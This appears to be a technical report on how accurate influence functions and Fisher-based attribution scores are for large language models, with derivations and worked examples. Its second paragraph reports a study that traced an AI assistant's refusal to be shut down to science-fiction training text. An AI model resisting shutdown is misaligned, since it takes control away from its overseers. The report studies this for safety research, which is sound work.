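# How reliable are influence functions and Fisher-based attributions for large language models?

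## What influence and Fisher estimates are, and how they can err

Researchers use influence functions and Fisher-based attributions to explain the behaviour of a trained neural network. An influence function estimates how a measured behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight during training. A Fisher-based attribution estimates how much one parameter, one direction in the internal activations, or one feature affects the model's output probabilities.

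Influence functions came out of robust statistics in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues looked, for example, for the training texts that most influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-scoring text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue. Whether a model learns such a reply from fiction matters for safety, and influence scores can help settle that only if they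 are reliable.

Both kinds of estimate depend on a curvature matrix that is too large to write out in full for a model of this size.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes a number called a logit for each token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average loss over the training texts.

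The gradient lists the slope of the loss along each parameter, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. A small step in a high-curvature direction raises the loss a lot, while even a large step in a flat direction barely raises it. A full description of curvature needs one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

All of this can be checked by hand in a model with one parameter. Suppose the same context occurs in ten training texts, followed by token A in eight of them and token B in two. The parameter s is the logit of A, and the logit of B is fixed at zero. The average loss is lowest when A has probability 0.8, at s = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At that point, the gradient is −0.2 on each text with A, which pushes s up, and +0.8 on each text with B, which pushes s down, so the ten gradients sum to zero. The curvature is 0.8 × 0.2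 = 0.16.

### From reweighting one example to the influence formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, θ₀ the parameters that minimise it, and z one of the examples. The behaviour to be explained, called the query, is a differentiable function f(θ), often the loss on one text. Koh and Liang give z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The minimiser moves as ε moves; call it θ(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

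∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The left-hand term contributes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ₀. The other term contributes ∇L(z, θ₀), because everything else in it still carries a factor ε and vanishes. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀),

and the chain rule turns this into a movement of the query:

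df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Removing z altogether means setting ε to −1/N. The two minus signs cancel, and the estimated change in f on removal is 1/N times the influence score

I(z) = ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀),

that is, query gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient.

The training gradient is the direction in which a training example pulls the parameters, and the query gradient is the direction in which the behaviour changes fastest. The inverse Hessian sits between them in the product and divides by curvature. Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training points. A pull along a flat direction moves the parameters far, because the move raises the loss on those other points only slightly.

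Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang, like Grosse and colleagues, keep the minus sign and so report what happens as an example gains weight. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, drop it and report what happens as the example loses weight. This report follows the latter convention. When the query is a loss, a positive score therefore means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) says that without a positively scored example, the model should be less confident in its prediction. The interpretation reverses when the query is a log-probability instead of a loss, so readers need to know the query to interpret the sign.

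In the one-parameter model, suppose the query is the loss on a new text in which B follows. Its gradient is 0.8. A training text with B scores 0.8 × (1/0.16) × 0.8 = 4. Dividing by the ten training texts, the formula predicts that removing this text should raise the query loss by 0.4. A training text with A scores −1, so removing it should lower the query loss by 0.1. When the model is refitted exactly, removing the B text raises the loss by 0.59 and removing the A text lowers it by 0.105. The formula gets both signs and the order right. Its estimate is nearly exact for the A text, which is one of eight, but about a third too low for the B text, which is one of only two.

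The derivation needs a true minimum and an invertible Hessian. It relies on the implicit function theorem. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) states that when the matrix is invertible, a small change of weight leads to exactly one nearby solution, which moves smoothly. Koh and Liang met both conditions by assuming a strictly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually meet neither, since developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions. Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional image classifier that had not converged. They added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian (damping), and the predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.86 with those they measured after removing examples and training further. This shows that the formula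 can work when its assumptions fail, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence that the formula works in a language model.

### The Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix

Inverting the Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction, so negative or near-zero curvature gives erratic scores. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

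Write u for the vector of logits and U for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. Write p for the vector of output probabilities and y for the vector with a one at the token that really came next and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R. The part G is the average over the data of

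Uᵀ S U, with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. This is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. It is the Hessian that would result if the logits were a linear function of the parameters. The remainder R collects the curvature of the network itself, with each logit's second derivatives weighted by the matching entry of p − y.

The error from dropping R, the difference between the Hessian and the GGN, depends on how well the model predicts. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds R by the size of the prediction errors, so R vanishes when the model fits every output perfectly. Natural text is too unpredictable for a perfect fit, so this argument alone does not justify dropping R for a language model. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec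 and colleagues, 2025) adds that R may contain useful positive or negative curvature, and that the habit of discarding it comes from optimisation, where numerical stability matters more than fidelity.

The Fisher matrix, by contrast, comes from statistics. For a context x from the data and an output ŷ drawn from the model's own distribution, let g be the gradient of log p(ŷ | x) with respect to the parameters. The Fisher matrix F is the average of the outer product g gᵀ over contexts and draws.

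For softmax cross-entropy, the GGN and the Fisher matrix are the same. By the chain rule, g = Uᵀ(ŷ − p), where ŷ is a one-hot vector, so the outer product is Uᵀ(ŷ − p)(ŷ − p)ᵀU. Since ŷ follows the distribution p, its mean is p, and the average of (ŷ − p)(ŷ − p)ᵀ is the covariance of ŷ, diag(p) − ppᵀ. This equals S, so F = G. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the general reason. When the output distribution belongs to an exponential family, the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the natural parameters does not depend on which output occurred. The logits are the natural parameters of a softmax. Martens also notes that the softmax has to count as part of the loss, not as part of the network that the GGN linearises.

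In the one-parameter model, the squared gradient is 0.04 when the draw is A and 0.64 when it is B. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.16, the curvature found earlier. The identity makes the method practical by replacing second derivatives with averages of squared gradients, but it holds only for outputs drawn from the model. Averaging over the outputs in the data instead gives the empirical Fisher, which Kunstner and colleagues show is generally a different matrix. The two agree in the one-parameter example because the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

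### The Fisher matrix as a measure of importance

The Fisher matrix also has a use that involves no training examples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new probability distribution is from an original one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, averaged over outputs drawn from the original distribution. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

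Suppose the parameters move by a small amount Δ. At Δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero and no linear term appears. The leading term is quadratic, and its coefficients are the entries of the Fisher matrix:

KL(p before ‖ p after) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ.

Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive this for parameters in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*. The same expansion works for activations, the intermediate values inside the network. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write the matrix for the last hidden state as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. For a change made earlier in the network, they multiply this matrix on both sides by the derivatives that carry the change forward. They point out that plain gradients would give zero everywhere when attributing a shift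 in the whole distribution, so the quadratic term is the first informative one.

Different choices of Δ give different importance scores:

- For a single parameter, Δ has one non-zero entry δ, and the score is ½ Fₖₖ δ², with Fₖₖ the parameter's diagonal entry.
- For a direction v in activation space and a step of length t, the score is ½ t² vᵀFv. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.
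- For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of strengths times directions, deleting a feature of strength a and direction d means Δ = −a d. The score is ½ a² dᵀFd.

The approximation is very good for small steps. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) perturbed activations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters and divided the measured divergence by the divergence predicted with no fitted constant. Over 99 measurements, the ratio had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

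Deleting something is often not a small step, though. In the one-parameter model, raising s by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00080 and a true one of 0.00078, while setting s to zero gives a predicted 0.154 and a true 0.193. Berman and colleagues ran into a related problem when they pruned image classifiers by setting the least important weights to zero. Ranking weights by Fₖₖ alone did worse than ranking them by size in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. Fₖₖ measures sensitivity at the trained value and leaves out how far the weight must move to reach zero. Rankings that combined sensitivity with distance beat both in all four combinations. These networks were small (at most about 540,000 parameters), but any score used to predict the effect of removing part of a model should also account for the size of the step.

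### Bias, variance and where they enter

Almost every number described so far is in practice estimated from random draws, so repeating the estimate with fresh draws would give different values. The bias is the gap between the average of those values over many repeats and the exact value of the formula. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. More draws reduce the variance but do not remove a bias that comes from a wrong formula.

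Sampling outputs, approximating curvature, and truncating each introduce error, and recent systems often do all three. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) builds its curvature matrix from outputs sampled from the model, replaces the exact matrix with a structured approximation, and then reduces each gradient to a short list of signs.

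**Sampling outputs** adds error to the curvature matrix when the average over ŷ is estimated from random draws. In the one-parameter model, where the true value is 0.16, a single draw gives an estimate of either 0.04 or 0.64. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.24, which is larger than the true value. Averaging a hundred draws reduces it to 0.024. In *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, Soen and Sun (2024) bound the variance of such estimators for neural networks and conclude that it is too large to neglect. Sampling can also add error to the query gradient when the behaviour to be explained is an average over generated answers.

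This noise does less harm to a KL score than to an influence score. A KL score uses F itself, so an unbiased estimate of F, made independently of Δ, gives an unbiased score. An influence score uses the inverse of F, and inverting a noisy estimate introduces bias. In the one-parameter model the true inverse is 6.25, but the inverse of a one-draw estimate is 25 four times in five and about 1.6 otherwise, which averages to 20.3. Niu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Bias in Inverting Random Sampling Matrices with Application to SSN*, call this inversion bias. In the classical case, where a Gaussian random projection compresses a matrix with d columns to m rows, the average inverse is too large by a factor of m/(m − d − 1), which is roughly two when there are twice as many rows as columns. The bias fades with more draws, but only once the draws far outnumber the directions that the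 inverse has to resolve.

**Approximating curvature** affects the middle factor, H⁻¹. The approximations are replacing the Hessian with the GGN, replacing the GGN with a matrix that has a convenient structure (K-FAC, for example, treats each layer separately), and damping. These choices mostly produce bias. A numerically stable matrix can also contribute almost nothing. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, tried an empirical Fisher built from 32 examples in a space of about 600 million dimensions. Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Fisher left its direction almost unchanged (an alignment of 0.987, where 1 means no change), so the resulting score was close to a plain comparison of gradients. Checking only for numerical problems would not have revealed this.

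**Truncating** affects the outer factors, which are the query gradient and the training gradients. According to Heo and colleagues, a single training gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, so storing one for every example is infeasible. Dropping coordinates removes their terms from the product. In an influence score, those terms can be positive or negative, so the truncated score can be too high or too low. In a KL score, every term along an eigenvector is positive or zero, so truncation can only lower the total. Liu and colleagues accept this underestimate by keeping only the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and report that it makes little difference in practice.

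The errors also interact. Heo and colleagues use the eigenvalues of their approximate curvature matrix to choose which gradient coordinates to consider keeping, so an error in that matrix can affect which coordinates they keep.

How much these errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, computes influence with the empirical Fisher and uses only the ranking of training sentences, not the magnitudes of their scores. An error that multiplies every score by the same factor, such as the Gaussian inflation above, leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking can change if the curvature matrix is too large in some directions and too small in others, because this alters the examples' scores relative to one another.

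### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Bias and variance describe how an estimate differs from the exact value of a formula. Even that exact value may not answer the question being asked. In the one-parameter model, the gap between 0.4 and 0.59 arose even though the gradients and curvature were exact and nothing was truncated. It came from using a derivative, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in weight, to estimate the effect of removing half of the evidence for B.

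In large models, what the formula estimates can differ much more from what we want to know. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximations against a target that stays closer to the trained parameters than full retraining does, and they acknowledge that they did not test how well this target captures the training phenomena of interest. The shutdown dialogue has a further mismatch, because a fine-tuned model wrote the reply while the influence scores describe the pretrained model. Even a perfect inverse Hessian for the pretrained model would not show what fine-tuning contributed.

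Sindlinger and colleagues raise a different problem of interpretation, which is that a training text can score highly for a query about some property because it shares another feature with the query that tends to occur alongside the property. They trained models with and without the texts that contain a given grammatical construction or fact, then checked which texts scored highly. The influential texts were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself.

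Fisher-based scores can be misread in a similar way. KL divergence measures how much probabilities shift, regardless of what the shift means. A feature that moves probability between two synonyms can score as high as one that turns a refusal into compliance, even when the estimate of F is exact.

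## What an influence score is supposed to predict

An influence score is usually meant to predict how the model would behave if one example had been missing from its training data. Researchers have defined this counterfactual in several ways, and the answers can differ even in sign, so the bias of a score has to be judged against a specific definition.

### Five candidate targets

Let f be the query, D the training set and z an example in D. Let ξ stand for the random choices in a training run, mainly the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

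- The leave-one-out effect is the value of f after training without z, minus its value after training on all of D. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define it for training that reaches a unique optimum both times, so that ξ makes no difference.
- The expected effect is the same difference averaged over ξ. It describes a training recipe, and a particular model trained with that recipe may respond differently.
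- The group effect is the change in f when a whole set of examples is missing. *STRIDE* (2026) treats this as the general case, with leave-one-out as a group of one.
- The training-run derivative holds ξ fixed and measures how fast the final f changes as z gains or loses weight in every update of that run.
- The proximal Bregman response is the change in f that results from adjusting the finished model to fit z worse, with penalties that keep its other predictions and its parameters close to their present values.

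The classical influence formula approximates the leave-one-out effect. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the Hessian is invertible, but language models usually meet neither condition. The formula also assumes that the change in a document's training weight is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear. This assumption usually causes little error when one document among millions is removed, unless almost no other documents cover the same material, but it often fails for large groups.

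### A target close to the finished model

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) traces the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. Retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes movement away from the trained ones, so the two can reach different solutions when many exist. Damping the curvature matrix acts like a penalty on distance from the trained parameters, and retraining has no such penalty. If the original training stopped before converging, more training changes the model even when no example is removed. The other two sources are the linear approximation and the error in solving the linear system.

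In their view, only the straight-line approximation and the inexact solution are errors. The starting point, the distance penalty and the unfinished training make influence functions answer a different question. They wrote that question down as the minimisation of

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained parameters, converged or not. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on example i, meaning the loss at the new outputs minus what a tangent line at the old outputs would predict. For cross-entropy loss, it equals the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones. The middle term rewards a worse fit to z, and ε = 1/N corresponds to removing it. The minimiser, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

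At ε = 0 the minimiser is θˢ, so the derivation no longer requires a converged model. The training targets are the old predictions, so every prediction error is zero at θˢ. The remainder R that separates the Hessian from the GGN therefore vanishes, and the second derivative is exactly the damped GGN, which is the GGN with λ added to the diagonal. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as exact for the PBRF, but this is true only of the PBRF's slope at ε = 0. Using that slope to predict the effect of removing the whole example still introduces the straight-line error.

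The targets can differ widely in the one-parameter model. Suppose training had stopped at s = 1, where token A has probability 0.73 instead of the optimal 0.8, and the query is again the loss on a text with B. Removing a training text with A and then training to the minimum raises the query loss by 0.19, even though the removal alone should lower it, because finishing the training raises s by more than the removal lowers it. The PBRF (with λ = 0) gives a fall of 0.105, and the influence formula gives a fall of 0.100. If a text with B is removed instead, the loss rises by 0.88 after training to the minimum, 0.36 under the PBRF and 0.27 according to the formula.

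Bae, Ng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with measured changes in test loss. For a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the trained parameters and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. In a two-layer transformer language model, unfinished training was the largest source of disagreement.

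These results support the way influence scores are computed more than the choice of the PBRF as their target. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, which is plausible because those tasks need a useful ranking, not an account of how the model was trained. But whether a model would have acquired a behaviour without certain documents is a question about a different training run, and the PBRF describes a small edit to a finished model.

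### One retraining is a noisy draw

The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch may also reflect noise, since two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average retrained output, which a better attribution method can reduce. The other is the variance of the retrained outputs around that average, which no attribution method can reduce because it does not come from the data.

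The effect of removing a single example can easily be much smaller than the variation between training runs. Suppose the query loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, and removing z changes its average by 0.0001. Even with 20,000 runs that include z and 20,000 that exclude it, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0001, as large as the effect itself.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats each training run as a draw from a distribution over models, and removing an example as a change to that distribution. On this view, leave-one-out is noisy but still meaningful, and a method can predict the change in the distribution well while correlating poorly with single retrainings. The paper illustrates this with common attribution methods that approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

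The distributional view also captures effects that an average hides. For example, a change to the data that made one run in twenty much worse and the others slightly better could have a mean effect of zero. In a one-dimensional regression task, removing one training point changed the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. In a digit classifier, the researchers used influence functions to pick examples whose removal would lower the variance of a measurement, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

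### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling methods track the effect of a training example z through the training updates. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update subtracts the learning rate η times the average gradient of a small batch. Lowering the weight of z changes the updates in which z appears. Each later update multiplies the resulting change in the parameters by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian on that update's batch. Adding up the contributions from all appearances of z gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to z's weight. This calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be inverted.

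Bae, Lin and colleagues simplified this sum by treating the average gradient and curvature as constant over K steps. In a direction with curvature σ, the classical formula multiplies the training gradient by 1/σ, and unrolling multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, both factors are 0.1 when the curvature is 10. When the curvature is 0.001, the classical factor is 1,000 and the unrolled one is about 10, because 100 steps of size 0.1 cannot move the parameters any further. A damped inverse, 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), gives 9.9 at the same curvature. So damping, which practitioners often tune by hand for numerical stability, also represents the limited length of training. SOURCE, the method Bae, Lin and colleagues built on this, divides the training run into a few segments and estimates each segment's average gradient and curvature from saved checkpoints (six in most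 of their experiments).

The connection also holds in the limit of long training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that when SGD with suitably shrinking steps settles at a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence formula plus a component along the flat directions. The proof allows non-convex losses, but it requires that the gradient of z have no component along those flat directions and that the non-zero curvatures stay clear of zero. In a small regression network, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction reached about 0.9 late in training. This result explains why a formula derived for convex losses can work on neural networks. It gives weaker support for using the formula on language models, because developers usually train them with the Adam optimiser and stop well before that limit.

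Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative of one specific training run exactly, with the seed and data order fixed, by working backwards through the run's saved states. Fixing the seed removes the irreducible error, because the prediction is for a single model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by training small added matrices, then repeated the fine-tuning with random 1% subsets of the data removed. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones, while the older, approximate methods did no better than chance. The comparison puts those methods at some disadvantage, because they are designed to predict an average over seeds. Still, it shows that a linear prediction can work for a language model when the derivative is correct. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%.

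For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to recover the derivatives for many queries at once. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in a training example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

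### The error left when curvature is exact

Even if the loss is convex and the Hessian is known exactly, the influence formula makes an error because its Hessian includes the curvature of the removed examples. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. In the converged one-parameter model, removing a text with B moves s by 0.69. The influence formula predicts 0.50, and the Newton step predicts 0.56.

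Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, proved how these errors grow for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Take n examples and d parameters, and remove k examples at random. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step in the parameters grows as

kd / n²,

while the distance between the Newton step and the influence estimate grows as

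(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n².

When the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of removed examples k, the distance between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step's estimate exceeds the Newton step's error by a factor of about √(d/k). Nearly all of the influence function's error then comes from using outdated curvature. For the worst choice of removed examples, the Newton step keeps this advantage when d is much larger than k, but the proven rates show no advantage when k is much larger than d.

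The theorem assumes that the number of removed examples, k, and the number of parameters, d, are both far below √n, where n is the number of training examples. A model with 8 billion parameters would need far more than 6 × 10¹⁹ training examples to meet that condition, so the theorem would not cover language models even if their training loss were convex. It is useful here as a best case. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that influence functions often get the pattern of a removal's effects right but significantly underestimate their size, especially when there are many parameters, and a better estimate of the Hessian would not fix that. The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, so practitioners rarely use it at scale.

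### Groups and the linear datamodelling score

Most methods predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) argues that this is rarely right. Two near-duplicates can each have a high score, but adding both to the training data has about the same effect as adding one, so the sum counts the shared effect twice.

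The standard test of attribution methods nevertheless uses such sums. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
3. Retrain on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the measured query.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, between the M sums and the M measurements.

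Suppose four training examples, a, b, c and d, have influence scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1 for a query loss. A positive score means the example lowers the loss, so the model trained on the subset with the highest total score should have the lowest loss. The losses in this table are invented for illustration.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
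| a, b | 7 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| a, d | 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| b, c | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| b, d | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| c, d | 0 | 6 | 2.9 | 6 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4. The LDS is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89.

Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS at 0.89. Adding 2 to every score would also leave it unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size, but would turn d from a harmful example into a helpful one. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores have the right size or sign.

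A low LDS is also ambiguous, because noise in the retraining lowers it. If seed noise made up half the variance of the measured outputs, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise but requires more training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trains five small GPT-2 models per subset, for a total of 500 runs.

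The LDS also depends on how much data the test removes. Bae, Lin and colleagues computed it for a range of subset sizes, and for every method they tried, the correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed. Noise could also explain that drop, but either way, a good LDS on half-sized subsets is little evidence that a method can predict a leave-one-out effect.

### A fact stated in a thousand documents

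The choice of target matters most when the training data are redundant. Suppose 1,000 training documents state a fact, and in each of them the same context is followed by token A. The context also appears in ten other texts, followed by A in one and by B in nine. A one-parameter model fitted to all 1,010 texts gives A a probability of 0.99. The query is the loss on A, which measures how well the model has learned the fact.

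Removing one of the thousand documents raises this loss by 0.0000089. The influence formula gives almost the same number, so it estimates the leave-one-out effect very accurately. A thousand such effects add up to 0.009. But removing all thousand documents lowers the probability of A to 0.1 and raises the loss by 2.29, more than 250 times the sum.

The expected effect, the training-run derivative and the PBRF are just as small when a single document is removed. Removing random subsets does not reveal the dependence either. If a random half of the documents is removed, the model still learns the fact from the other half, and the loss rises by only 0.009. Among the five targets, only the effect of removing the right group is large, and the purpose of attribution is usually to find that group.

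The ranking is also misleading. Removing one of the nine texts with B lowers the loss by 0.00099, about a hundred times the effect of removing a document that states the fact. A list sorted by the size of influence would therefore start with the nine texts that contradict what the model learned.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a model masters a topic from a single example. Once every topic has at least two examples, every leave-one-out effect is zero. The paper contrasts this with the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the data could arrive, and so divides a topic's value equally among its examples. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) proposes Shapley values for language models for a similar reason: an example's leave-one-out score drops once a similar example joins the training set.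 In the thousand-document case, dividing the total effect this way gives each document about 0.0023, which is a sensible division of credit but does not predict the effect of removing any one document.

The most direct evidence of how redundant real training sets are comes from image generators. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) measured how far a generated image can change when one unit of training data is missing, where a unit was a single image, all images of one person or all images by one artist. To avoid retraining for every omission, Dai and Gifford trained several component models on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their outputs. Switching off every component trained on a unit removes all trace of it, while each other unit was used to train at least one remaining component.

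They trained 24 such ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images. The larger the training set, the less any single omission could change a generated image. One image is a smaller share of a larger set, so they also split the data into 96 units and removed one unit at a time to keep the removed share constant. The effect still shrank as the data grew. For 14 of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits, no omission changed any pixels.

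Dai and Gifford conjecture that training sets encode the important features redundantly, and that other kinds of model should behave the same way because the redundancy is in the data. The constant-share experiment fits this well, but they did not test language models or check whether removing duplicates restores attributability. They confirmed the effect with ordinary models retrained from scratch only for sets of 256 and 1,024 images, so the result at larger scale relies on their averaging design. They also point out that production image models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, and such an output can be attributable no matter how large the training set is. Their findings also don't rule out attribution to large groups.

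### When training has several stages

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a broad corpus and then fine-tune it on narrower data, such as example dialogues. Measuring the effect of removing a pretraining document would require rerunning pretraining without it and then repeating the same fine-tuning. The classical formula, applied to the pooled data, estimates a different effect because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets at once, whereas fine-tuning may have overwritten part of what the model learned in pretraining.

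SOURCE handles this by carrying the pretraining document's effect through fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, a share e^(−ηKσ) of the effect survives K steps at learning rate η. The effect therefore survives mainly in directions where the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn, and SOURCE scored well against methods that pooled the data.

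Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, took a different route. They assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters and add a penalty of strength α on the distance between the two. The score becomes

∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt),

where "pt" marks pretraining and "ft" fine-tuning. This version beat the single-stage formula on their test of tracing facts to pretraining texts. Up to a constant, the surviving share here is α/(σ + α), which falls off much more slowly than the exponential in SOURCE. At a curvature of 1, with α = 0.1 and ηK = 10, the penalty model keeps 9% of the pretraining effect and SOURCE keeps 0.005%. The two methods could therefore rank the same pretraining documents quite differently, and the one that comes closer to the truth depends on whether fine-tuning behaves more like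 a fixed number of gradient steps or like a pull back towards the pretrained model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored outputs, is harder still. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that attribution methods exist for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but that a critical gap remains for reinforcement learning. Part of the difficulty is that removing one early output changes the model that generates all the later ones, so "the same training data without z" is undefined until we specify whether to keep the later outputs or have the changed model generate new ones.

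## Estimating the Fisher matrix from sampled outputs

Computing an influence score usually requires a curvature matrix, which for a language model is usually an estimate of the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is defined using an average over every token the model could have produced. Researchers handle that average in three ways that give different numbers, and papers sometimes call all three "the Fisher".

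### Three estimators and one example

Suppose a model outputs token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, and its only parameter is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 when the output is A and −0.9 when it is B, so the squared gradients are 0.01 and 0.81.

- The exact expectation weights both outputs by the model's probabilities: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.
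- The Monte Carlo estimate draws a token from the model and squares its gradient. One draw gives 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 otherwise. This is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.24.
- The empirical Fisher uses the token that follows in the data. It gives 0.01 if the data always continue with A, and 0.41 if they continue with A and B equally often.

Computing the exact expectation is rarely practical. *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) counts the backward passes required for a layer of Llama 2-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Taking every possible token at every position of a 2,048-token text would need about 66 million passes, each a full run of the gradient computation through the network. The main exception is the last hidden state, where the formula Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W needs no backward pass.

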